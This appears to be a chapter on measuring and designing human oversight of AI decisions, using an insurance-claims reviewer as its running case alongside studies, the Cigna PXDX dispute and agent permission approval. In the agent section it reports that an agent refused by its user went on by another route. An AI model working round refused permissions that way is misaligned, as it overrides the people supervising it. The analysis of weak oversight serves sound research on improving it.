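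A good test result before launch may not last. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present. In two of the three groups with recommendations, that threshold fell further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

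Participants in this experiment scored a hit by correctly spotting a theme, not by catching an AI error, so the result doesn't show that overseers get worse with practice. But people can start making different mistakes while their accuracy stays the same, as they did here, so the insurer should record H and F separately. It should measure both again once the reviewer has settled in and after any substantial update to the system.

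### Seeding errors in live work

Airports have an established way to test a human check while it is in use. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the image or lets it through, she sees a message saying that it was a test and whether she caught it. Over some weeks, the airport measures each screener's hit rate under real working conditions.

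The insurer can seed errors in a similar way, though a claim is harder to fake than an X-ray image. It can take a settled claim with a known answer, change the names and dates, attach a wrong recommendation and put the file in her queue. The software has to intercept her decision so that no payment or letter goes out.

Seeded errors should resemble mistakes the system actually makes. When Peh and colleagues told a language model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now use ordinary code to insert errors after the model has replied. They copy the types of error that published studies have found common in machine-written summaries, such as omissions and unsupported additions.

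Suppose the insurer seeds five errors a day and the reviewer catches 36 of the first 60. Her measured hit rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 71 per cent. If a colleague catches 44 of 60, the difference could easily be luck. To measure a hit rate to within five percentage points, the insurer needs about 370 seeded errors, or 74 working days at this pace. Seeded errors can therefore show fairly quickly that a team misses a lot, but they're a poor basis for ranking its members or setting bonuses.

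The false-alarm rate needs to be measured even more carefully. Suppose the reviewer overturns 10 of 200 outputs known to be correct. Her true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent, which means between 11 and 35 wrong overrides a day in live work. The uncertainty about her hit rate is only about two errors a day. So when errors are rare, the insurer should devote most of its testing to correct outputs, although seeding programmes tend to concentrate on incorrect ones.

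Seeding has other limits:

- It only covers errors that someone thought of. If nobody at the insurer has noticed that the system penalises handwritten receipts, nobody will write a seed about it.
- It makes errors more common, which tends to make people more alert, so the measured hit rate may be too high. Five seeds a day would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2 to about 3.2 per cent.
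- Staff may learn to recognise the seeds, especially if the insurer reuses them.
- Someone who pastes files into a chatbot is testing the chatbot. Peh and colleagues gave a current commercial model drafts with planted errors along with the source material, and it corrected every error in 15 runs out of 15.

That result also suggests testing software on the seeds. If the software catches most of them, the insurer may do better to run it on every claim and give the reviewer the ones it flags. However, a model that can correct office drafts may not be able to judge a claim for a burst pipe.

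Managers should tell staff that their work includes planted test cases and what will happen to the results. A reviewer who discovers a secret test will reasonably suspect that her employer is collecting evidence against her.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Many organisations skip all this and report how often staff disagree with the machine. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. The Eticas Foundation, which audited it externally in 2022, reported that officers kept the automatic risk level in about 95 per cent of cases. Polish job-centre clerks kept the profiling tool's result in just over 99 per cent of cases.

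Such figures look like proof of rubber-stamping, but an override rate mixes good overrides with bad ones. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

The Polish clerks could in principle have corrected every mistake if the tool put half a per cent of people in the wrong group, but at most one mistake in 20 if it misplaced 20 per cent. Spanish officers who change 5 per cent of risk levels could likewise be catching every error, or at most a fifth of them if a quarter of the levels are wrong. The case against the Polish check rests on what clerks said about their time and authority, and the override rate adds little until someone measures the tool's errors.

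A higher override rate is no more informative than a lower one. The claims reviewer overrides about 6 per cent of recommendations. A colleague who overrode 24 claims a day at random would have the same rate but would catch only one error every two days. Once the insurer knows that its system is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, however, it can conclude that the reviewer overturned at least 4 correct recommendations in every 100 reviewed.

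An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also shows that frequent disagreement does not prove that a check works. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. A manager who saw them reject the advice 45 per cent of the time might have thought they were scrutinising it closely. If every recommendation from the biased AI counts as one to reject, their hit rate equalled their false-alarm rate and d′ was zero. This calculation is rough because a biased AI also gives some sound advice.

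According to the European Commission (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. Participants' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So an employer that wants overseers to catch discrimination has to tell them so and test for it by comparing outcomes between groups, because each hiring decision may look fine on its own.

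The insurer can learn more from real decisions by having an expert re-decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The sample must include claims on which the reviewer agreed with the system, because these include her misses. In 20 working days she overrides 488 recommendations and accepts 7,512. Suppose the expert examines 100 of the overrides and finds 20 justified, which implies about 98 in all. The expert also examines 751 of the agreements and finds 6 errors, which implies about 60 in all. Her estimated hit rate is 98/(98 + 60), or 62 per cent.

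With only 6 errors found, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. But the 100 overrides are enough to show clearly that most of her overrides are wrong, and an expert could review them in a few days. If only one sample can be reviewed, the overrides are the better choice, though reviewing them won't show what she misses.

Appeals reveal errors that both the system and the reviewer let through. If a customer appeals against a refusal and wins, the insurer can look up whether the reviewer agreed with the system or overrode it. It should treat the number of successful appeals as a minimum count of errors. Customers are unlikely to appeal against payments they should not have received, and many people with good cases never appeal, perhaps including those who were refused because of untidy paperwork. A low number of reversals might mean that the check works or that a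 long form discourages people from appealing.

### Whether the pair does better than the machine

The insurer's figures are not unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

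The average combines gains and losses. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

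Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the same pattern appears in research on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so individual figures may change.

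A system that is nearly always right seems to make the shortfall worse. Rieger and colleagues (2025) examine why people often get disappointing results from highly reliable decision aids, and possible remedies. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites that paper and lists examples from radiology, baggage screening and face matching in which people assisted by a more accurate system did worse than the system alone. It suggests that people who are responsible for a decision feel they must contribute something and underestimate how good the system is.

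*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a signal detection task with and without an aid. They never used the aid as well as they could have, and they fell furthest short when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest. This fits the claims example, where the best threshold for overriding rises steeply as errors become rarer, and a reviewer who keeps overriding at her usual rate does more and more harm.

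Some researchers think people can do better than the experiments suggest. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review. Only 10 had a condition where participants learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the human and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. No study deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

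A claims reviewer who hears nothing about her past decisions is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback. Planting test cases in her work and showing her the result of each one immediately would give her feedback, as it does for airport screeners.

Most of the experiments in these reviews measured average performance on tasks where a person made the final decision using the AI's advice. A check that slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if it prevents a few disasters, but the pooled figures cannot show whether it does.

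### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. He argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer every objection to its risk score by saying that an official makes the final decision, and when the score does harm, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

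Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that their proposed human oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the system. He does not propose simply removing the official.

Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that most experiments tested people who had little chance to learn, so the claim that people cannot oversee AI effectively may be too strong. Sterz and colleagues treat effective oversight as dependent on conditions an organisation can provide or withhold. On that view, the failures Green collects may reflect overseers who lacked time, information or authority, rather than a limit on what people can do. This counts against a general claim of impossibility, but it is less useful to an agency that has not provided those conditions, which is the kind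 of agency Green is worried about.

Gaube and colleagues instead reply that oversight is one layer of a larger safety structure, alongside technical safeguards, monitoring of results over time and legal controls, so nobody should expect it to compensate for a bad system on its own. They also accept much of Green's worry, warning that a badly designed check creates an illusion of control. The EDPS partly agrees with Green too. It recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were acting autonomously.

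It is also hard to know what agencies would do without the policies. Green's argument about legitimacy is strongest if an agency that could not promise human review would have abandoned the algorithm. Some would have, but others would have run it with nobody watching, leaving people wrongly refused a benefit with one fewer chance of having the mistake noticed. A human reviewer can also do things that accuracy figures don't measure, such as listening to an explanation or reporting that the whole system has gone wrong.

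Green seems right about who should bear the burden of proof. The insurer introduced the system and can measure how well the check works, whereas a customer with a refusal letter can't. If the insurer tells customers or regulators that a person reviews every claim, it should be able to say how many errors that person catches.

### When to redesign or drop a check

The fix depends on which number is bad. If d′ is low, the reviewer cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and urging her to be more vigilant will only raise both her rates. Gaube and colleagues suggest asking whether overseers have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The insurer could retest her on fresh claims with no time limit. If d′ rises, she needed more time; if it doesn't, the file is probably missing the evidence, or nobody has taught her what it means.

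If her d′ is reasonably high but her threshold for overriding does not suit the costs of each kind of mistake, she may need only to learn those costs and how her past overrides turned out. Her reluctance to override may also have a cause outside her judgement, such as a supervisor who dislikes overrides, in which case the insurer has to deal with the supervisor.

If the errors are too rare, the insurer can narrow the check. Suppose it can pick out a group of 50 claims, from the 400, that contains 5 of the 8 errors. The reviewer sees only those 50. At her old hit and false-alarm rates, about 7 wrong decisions remain, slightly fewer than with no check. But she now has almost ten minutes for each claim. If that raises her hit rate to 80 per cent and lowers her false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, about 5 remain. The insurer should still sample the 350 claims she no longer sees, in case more errors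 start to appear among them.

The insurer should drop the check if, after such changes, it still does customers and the company more harm than it prevents, or if its only remaining purpose is to put a name on the file. It should also drop the check if the overseer has no access to anything that would reveal an error.

Dropping the check does not make the system fit to run alone. If its errors are few, minor and easy to reverse, the insurer can automate those claims, tell customers it has done so, and spend the reviewer's salary on sampling and quicker appeals. If the errors are serious and neither people nor software can catch them in time, the insurer should stop using the system for those claims. If the law requires a human check that the insurer cannot make work, it will have to settle those claims by hand.

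## Setting the workload and pace of checking

An insurer that keeps its human check has to decide how many claims one person can handle in a day. The reviewer, with 400 claims to check in an eight-hour day, has 72 seconds for each only if she never stops. If she spends an hour on breaks and messages, she has 63 seconds for each.

### Calculating capacity

The usual mistake is to divide the day by the number of claims and call the result the time for a check. The insurer should start with how long a proper check takes. It can give reviewers claims with known answers, allow two, four or eight minutes for each, and find the point after which extra time no longer helps them tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Suppose that point is four minutes. Then

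claims per person = 420 ÷ 4 = 105

people needed = 400 ÷ 105 = 3.8

The load needs about four people, and the insurer has given it to one.

Four minutes is an average. Perhaps 320 of the claims have one clear receipt and take two minutes each, while the other 80 have long attachments and take 12 minutes each. At 63 seconds a claim, the reviewer has too little time even for the easy ones and less than a tenth of what she needs for the long ones. A quota of 105 claims per reviewer would also be unfair unless the manager shares out the long files evenly, because someone who received 40 of them would need eight hours for those alone.

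Staff also have to write up the claims they override. If the team overrides 15 claims a day and each write-up takes ten minutes, the number of people needed rises to 4.2. If holidays, illness and training leave staff at their desks on 85 per cent of working days, the insurer has to employ five people to have enough on an average day.

The team also needs some spare capacity. Leaving the write-ups aside, four people can check 420 claims a day, which is 20 more than usually arrive. If a storm brings in 600 claims one day, 180 are left over, and the team needs nine working days to catch up. A fifth person would cut the leftover claims to 75, and the team could clear them the next day. A team that is nine days behind will probably start checking faster than it should, without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

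### What each arrangement lets through

An insurer that won't hire more reviewers has to leave some claims unchecked, make customers wait or automate less. The table compares some of these choices, using the earlier assumptions that the system gets 8 claims in 400 wrong, a missed error costs £5,000 and a wrong override costs £250. A rushed reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and overturns 5 per cent of correct recommendations. With four minutes per claim, she catches 80 per cent and overturns 2 per cent. The 105 riskiest claims contain 6 of the 8 errors.

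| Arrangement, per 400 claims | Reviewers | Errors let through | Right outputs overturned | Daily cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 8 | 0 | £40,000 |
| Every claim, 63 seconds each | 1 | 3.2 | 19.6 | £20,900 |
| Every claim, four minutes each | 4 | 1.6 | 7.8 | £10,000 |
| 105 riskiest claims, four minutes each | 1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | £16,500 |
| 105 random claims, four minutes each | 1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | £32,100 |

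On these figures, three extra reviewers save about £10,900 a day compared with one rushed reviewer, far more than their wages. The reviewers still miss errors that nobody could spot from the file, even with unlimited time.

A reviewer who checks only the riskiest claims misses as many errors as one who rushes through every claim, but she wrongly overturns about a tenth as many recommendations. The errors she misses are in claims that the sorting method rates as safe. If that method relies on the same data as the claims system, it may miss the same errors, leaving the same kinds of customer unprotected every day.

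A simple version is to check every recommendation to refuse and let the payments through unchecked. If 90 of the 400 recommendations are refusals, checking them takes six hours. A person would then read every refusal properly before it went out, but the insurer would pay every fraudulent claim the system missed.

Checking a random sample of claims misses nearly 80 per cent of the errors, so it gives customers little protection. But it does show how often the system is wrong on claims that nobody thought risky. The reviewer could check 85 risky claims a day and 20 chosen at random from the rest. In a month she would check 400 of these random claims and find perhaps three errors. If she found ten, the insurer would know that something had changed.

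The insurer could hold claims back until the reviewer is ready for them. Every claim would be checked, but she clears 105 a day while 400 arrive, so after 20 working days 5,900 families would be waiting, which is 56 days of work for her. Holding claims back makes sense after a storm, when the queue will eventually shrink, but it can't make up for a permanent shortage of staff.

The insurer could automate fewer decisions by having staff settle the 80 long claims by hand and check the system's recommendations on the rest. If settling a long claim takes 20 minutes, the insurer needs about five people, and customers are exposed to the staff's mistakes on those claims instead of the system's. A proper check of a long claim already takes 12 minutes, so the system was saving only eight minutes per claim.

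### When speed wins

In many US states, a doctor has to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported from internal company documents that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

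Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare the test or treatment on each claim with a list of the conditions it would pay to test or treat that way. Doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Each month the company's doctors received a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

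Spending 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. Spending four minutes on each would take 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 70 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and be inefficient.

Cigna had previously dealt with this shortage by paying claims. Processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves, so paying the claim was often cheaper. Denials became worth issuing once they cost almost nothing to process. For example, Cigna paid every claim for one nerve test without review until it added the test to the list. An internal presentation estimated that adding it would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

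Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that patients had already received the care in question. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in the lawsuit that followed, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial.

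The dispute is therefore partly about what a proper check includes. A doctor can compare two codes much faster than she can read a patient's records. But if comparing codes is enough, the doctor seems to add little, because the software has already compared them.

Customers sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits and three of the six plaintiffs, but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Cigna had argued that its doctors' control over PXDX met the health plan's requirement that a medical director decide what is medically necessary. The judge replied that the plan did not let an algorithm make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

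That ruling concerned whether the case could go ahead, and the facts are still in dispute. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar case was under way in Connecticut.

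Pressure for speed also affects careful reviewers. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe Debby Day, who reviewed cases that Cigna's nurses had marked for denial. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, preventing an almost certain denial. But she cleared fewer cases than many colleagues, and she says her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. Cigna calls her a "disgruntled" former employee, according to Newser, and denies that its policies encourage denials.

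Ranking staff by speed has the same effect whether they check people's work, as Day did, or a machine's. The minutes she spent on the newborn's file lowered her count, which did not include the error she caught.

Nurses on the advice lines of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health care company, describe similar pressure. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses say managers routinely criticise those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time affects their monthly scores. They also say they used to get about ten minutes after a call to finish their notes or collect themselves, but now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess staff and says people review its monitoring tools' output.

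Shortening the gap between calls is an obvious way to increase output. A nurse whose calls all last 15 minutes can take 17 calls in seven hours with a ten-minute gap and 27 with a 30-second gap. The nurses say the pace can make them miss important cues about a patient's condition. It is unclear whether the pace harms patients. Nurses don't learn what happens after a call, and a 2024 records request found no patient complaints to the state regulator about call times. The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, because a caller who received too little advice may never find out.

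The Kaiser nurses' account is better evidence about pace than about oversight, because the software monitors them more than they supervise it. Their account is consistent with a 2023 survey of call centres in four countries, which The Markup also describes. Workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor staff reported less time between calls and were more likely to report feeling emotionally drained. The survey did not measure their mistakes.

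### Fatigue from overseeing AI

Researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside use the term "brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. They surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers, and 14 per cent of those who used AI said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Some described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, with slower decisions and headaches.

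Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting text that a model had written, reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Among those with brain fry, 34 per cent intended to leave their employer, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

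All of these findings are self-reported, and the main question asked people to report both their tiredness and its cause. The question also combined using AI with overseeing it. According to ITPro, brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in software development and about 9 per cent in management. The oversight figures compare different workers, so the link between checking and fatigue may only reflect that demanding jobs involve more of both. Respondents said they made more small mistakes when they felt this way, but this does not establish a fall in hit rate.

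AI may also lighten work. Axios reports that brain fry can decrease when AI replaces routine or repetitive tasks. Rogelberg cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that workers are 33 per cent more productive in each hour they use generative AI. Rogelberg also cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that found productivity gains in customer service and software development but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy. Allianz's German pet insurer processes about half its claims without staff, which takes those claims out of the checking queue.

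Higher output per hour does not necessarily make employees' days easier, because the employer can fill the freed time with more work. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed a 200-person technology company for eight months and found that AI tools could increase employees' workload, which led to more burnout. So even if the claims system saves the insurer three hours a day, the reviewer's job may not get easier if the insurer raises her quota.

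The BCG survey found less brain fry where managers gave training and support. The Berkeley researchers suggest keeping AI work to one part of the day and pausing before a difficult decision. That may help with tiredness, but someone whose whole job is checking is likely to lose attention during a long unbroken block. The insurer could instead alternate an hour of checking with an hour of phone calls or complaints, and use seeded errors to test whether staff keep catching mistakes at the same rate.

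#### Correcting the same fault every day

Some of the strain may come from correcting a system's errors without the power to fix their cause. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that people who do this continuously keep the system reliable while the system gets the credit. They connect this work to moral injury, a term from trauma research for the harm done when an institution forces someone to take part in or witness wrongs they cannot prevent. They present no data, and "moral injury" may be too strong a term for correcting a misread receipt. It seems less exaggerated for a reviewer who sees the system recommend refusing the same kind of honest customer every morning.

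Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe Susan, a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends much of her shift looking for errors in AI-written summaries and orders. She had also spent a week trying to find someone who could override the AI system that sets her shifts, and found no one. Because Susan is a composite, her story illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

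A manager can at least measure the time spent on repeat corrections. If three of the eight daily errors come from handwritten receipts, and each override takes ten minutes to write up, the team spends up to ten hours a month recording the same correction. That figure is a good reason to press the provider for a fix, and it gives staff some evidence that their corrections have an effect.

#### Alerts

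Alerts take time from the same 420 minutes. The fraud alarm in the earlier example produced about 21 warnings a day. At four minutes each, they would take the reviewer about 84 minutes, a fifth of her checking time. If her manager adds the alarm without reducing her quota, she has to skimp on other claims or close the warnings unread, a habit known as alert fatigue.

Before switching on an alarm, the insurer should multiply the number of warnings it expects by the time needed to investigate one. If staff don't have that much time, the insurer should raise the threshold or leave the alarm off, because a warning that staff have learned to ignore may still look like a safeguard to everyone else.

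### Supervising several agents

Someone who supervises AI agents can face hundreds of permission requests in one session, because an agent carries out a task in many steps and may ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Most published figures come from software development.

Anthropic has analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Resilient Cyber, users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, which removes the requests altogether, about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. These figures record what people did, so they avoid the problems of a survey. But like an override rate, the approval rate does not show how many of the decisions were right.

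Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust". The Decoder reports that experienced users may also set more ambitious tasks and that the product was improving. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder says not much more often. This may mean that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work as it happens, stepping in when something looks odd.

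*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Usage records cannot distinguish a tired user from a trusting one, because both click the same button. A company could find out more by planting requests that people ought to refuse and comparing how many they catch early and late in a session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but so far this is only a hypothesis.

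*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Because the study collected only reports of trouble, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

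The capacity calculation works for agents too:

agents per person = 60 ÷ (requests per agent per hour × minutes per request)

If each agent makes 12 requests an hour and a proper check takes two minutes, one person can supervise two agents, with 12 minutes an hour to spare. If she also needs 30 seconds before each check to remember what the agent was doing, two agents take up the whole hour. A manager who assigns her ten agents has in effect chosen automatic approval, even if the policy requires her to check every request.

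Refusing an agent's requests adds to the supervisor's workload. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the intended limit. More detailed logs may not help, because someone has to read them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between approving requests repeatedly and relying on an automated review they cannot inspect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests a middle course, in which low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. The agent would also confirm the goal before starting and keep checkpoints so that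 people can undo mistakes they missed.

Like checking claims by risk, this approach lets through any harmful action that looks harmless, and the setup.py request shows how easily that can happen. Undoing mistakes works well for code changes but less well once an agent has sent a customer a refusal letter, so the insurer should save its reviewer's limited time for actions that are hard to undo.

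## Designing the check and keeping overseers skilled

Extra time helps only if the reviewer spends it checking, and the design of her tools affects whether she does. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

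### Whose answer comes first

The insurer can show the system's recommendation as soon as the reviewer opens a claim, or hold it back until she has entered her own decision. Holding it back is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples that include checklists and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

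The best-known test is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In the plain versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, people saw the suggestion only after they had made their own choice, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button.

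| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI, plain versions | AI, forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people did far better with forcing than without it, but still much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing also seems to have made people use the AI's good suggestions a little less. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a simple delay.

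On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it reduces mistakes overall only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The insurer's system is wrong one time in 50. If its reviewer's accuracy changed by the same amounts, she would catch about 1.5 more errors a day and make about 20 more wrong overrides. With a missed error at £5,000 and a wrong override at £250, the change would still save about £2,700 a day. A meal-planning result may not apply exactly to insurance claims, but it suggests reserving forcing for decisions where a missed error costs far more than a needless override.

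Later tests are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy it.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep specialists do their usual task of marking arousals, brief disruptions in sleep that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders, on overnight recordings. The specialists tended to undercount, but by about 24 percentage points less when they marked a recording alone and then reviewed it with the AI than when they had the AI from the start. Each arrangement used a different patient's recording,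 so some of the difference may come from the recordings.

Judging first also took about twice as long. The median session lasted 38 minutes without explanations and 18 minutes when the AI helped from the start. Six of the eight specialists preferred to have the AI's help from the start. One thought this was easier for experienced staff but "somewhat tempting for newcomers".

An employer should expect some resistance. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort in many kinds of tasks. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing versions as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A staff satisfaction survey is therefore a poor way to choose between designs.

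Another option is to never show reviewers the AI's recommendation. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a tiebreaker settles their disagreements. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, even with explanations, except where people's own accuracy was no better than a coin flip. People given advice did worse partly because they weren't good enough at telling good advice from bad, and partly because they relied on the advice too little.

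An arrangement that outperforms people who have advice may still do worse than the system alone. Suppose the insurer's reviewer and a colleague who acts as tiebreaker each settle 90 per cent of claims correctly without help, and that the two people and the system make mistakes independently of one another. The reviewer and the system would disagree on about 46 claims a day, and about 5 wrong decisions a day would remain, compared with 8 for the system alone. If the two people were right only 80 per cent of the time, about 19 would remain. The insurer should measure its staff's unaided accuracy before it pays for this arrangement.

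The insurer could also ask for an independent judgement on only some claims. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest that if a warning can pick out likely AI errors with no added effort, independent work on the flagged cases gives better results than independent work on every case. The 90 daily recommendations to refuse are an obvious place to start. But if the insurer hides the recommendation only on those claims, the reviewer will soon realise that a hidden recommendation means "refuse", so the insurer has to hide some recommendations to pay as well.

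### What explanations and confidence scores do

An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing without making it easier to check. In the meal experiment, the AI's errors came from failing to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. It then gave carbohydrate and flavour figures for replacing a different one. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed the omission. Few did, perhaps because the figures drew their attention to the choice of replacement.

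Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. Fluent text from a language model might make this worse by sounding more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but finds no study that tested it directly.

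Explanations help when they make answers easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats the decision to check as a trade-off between effort and benefit. Five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

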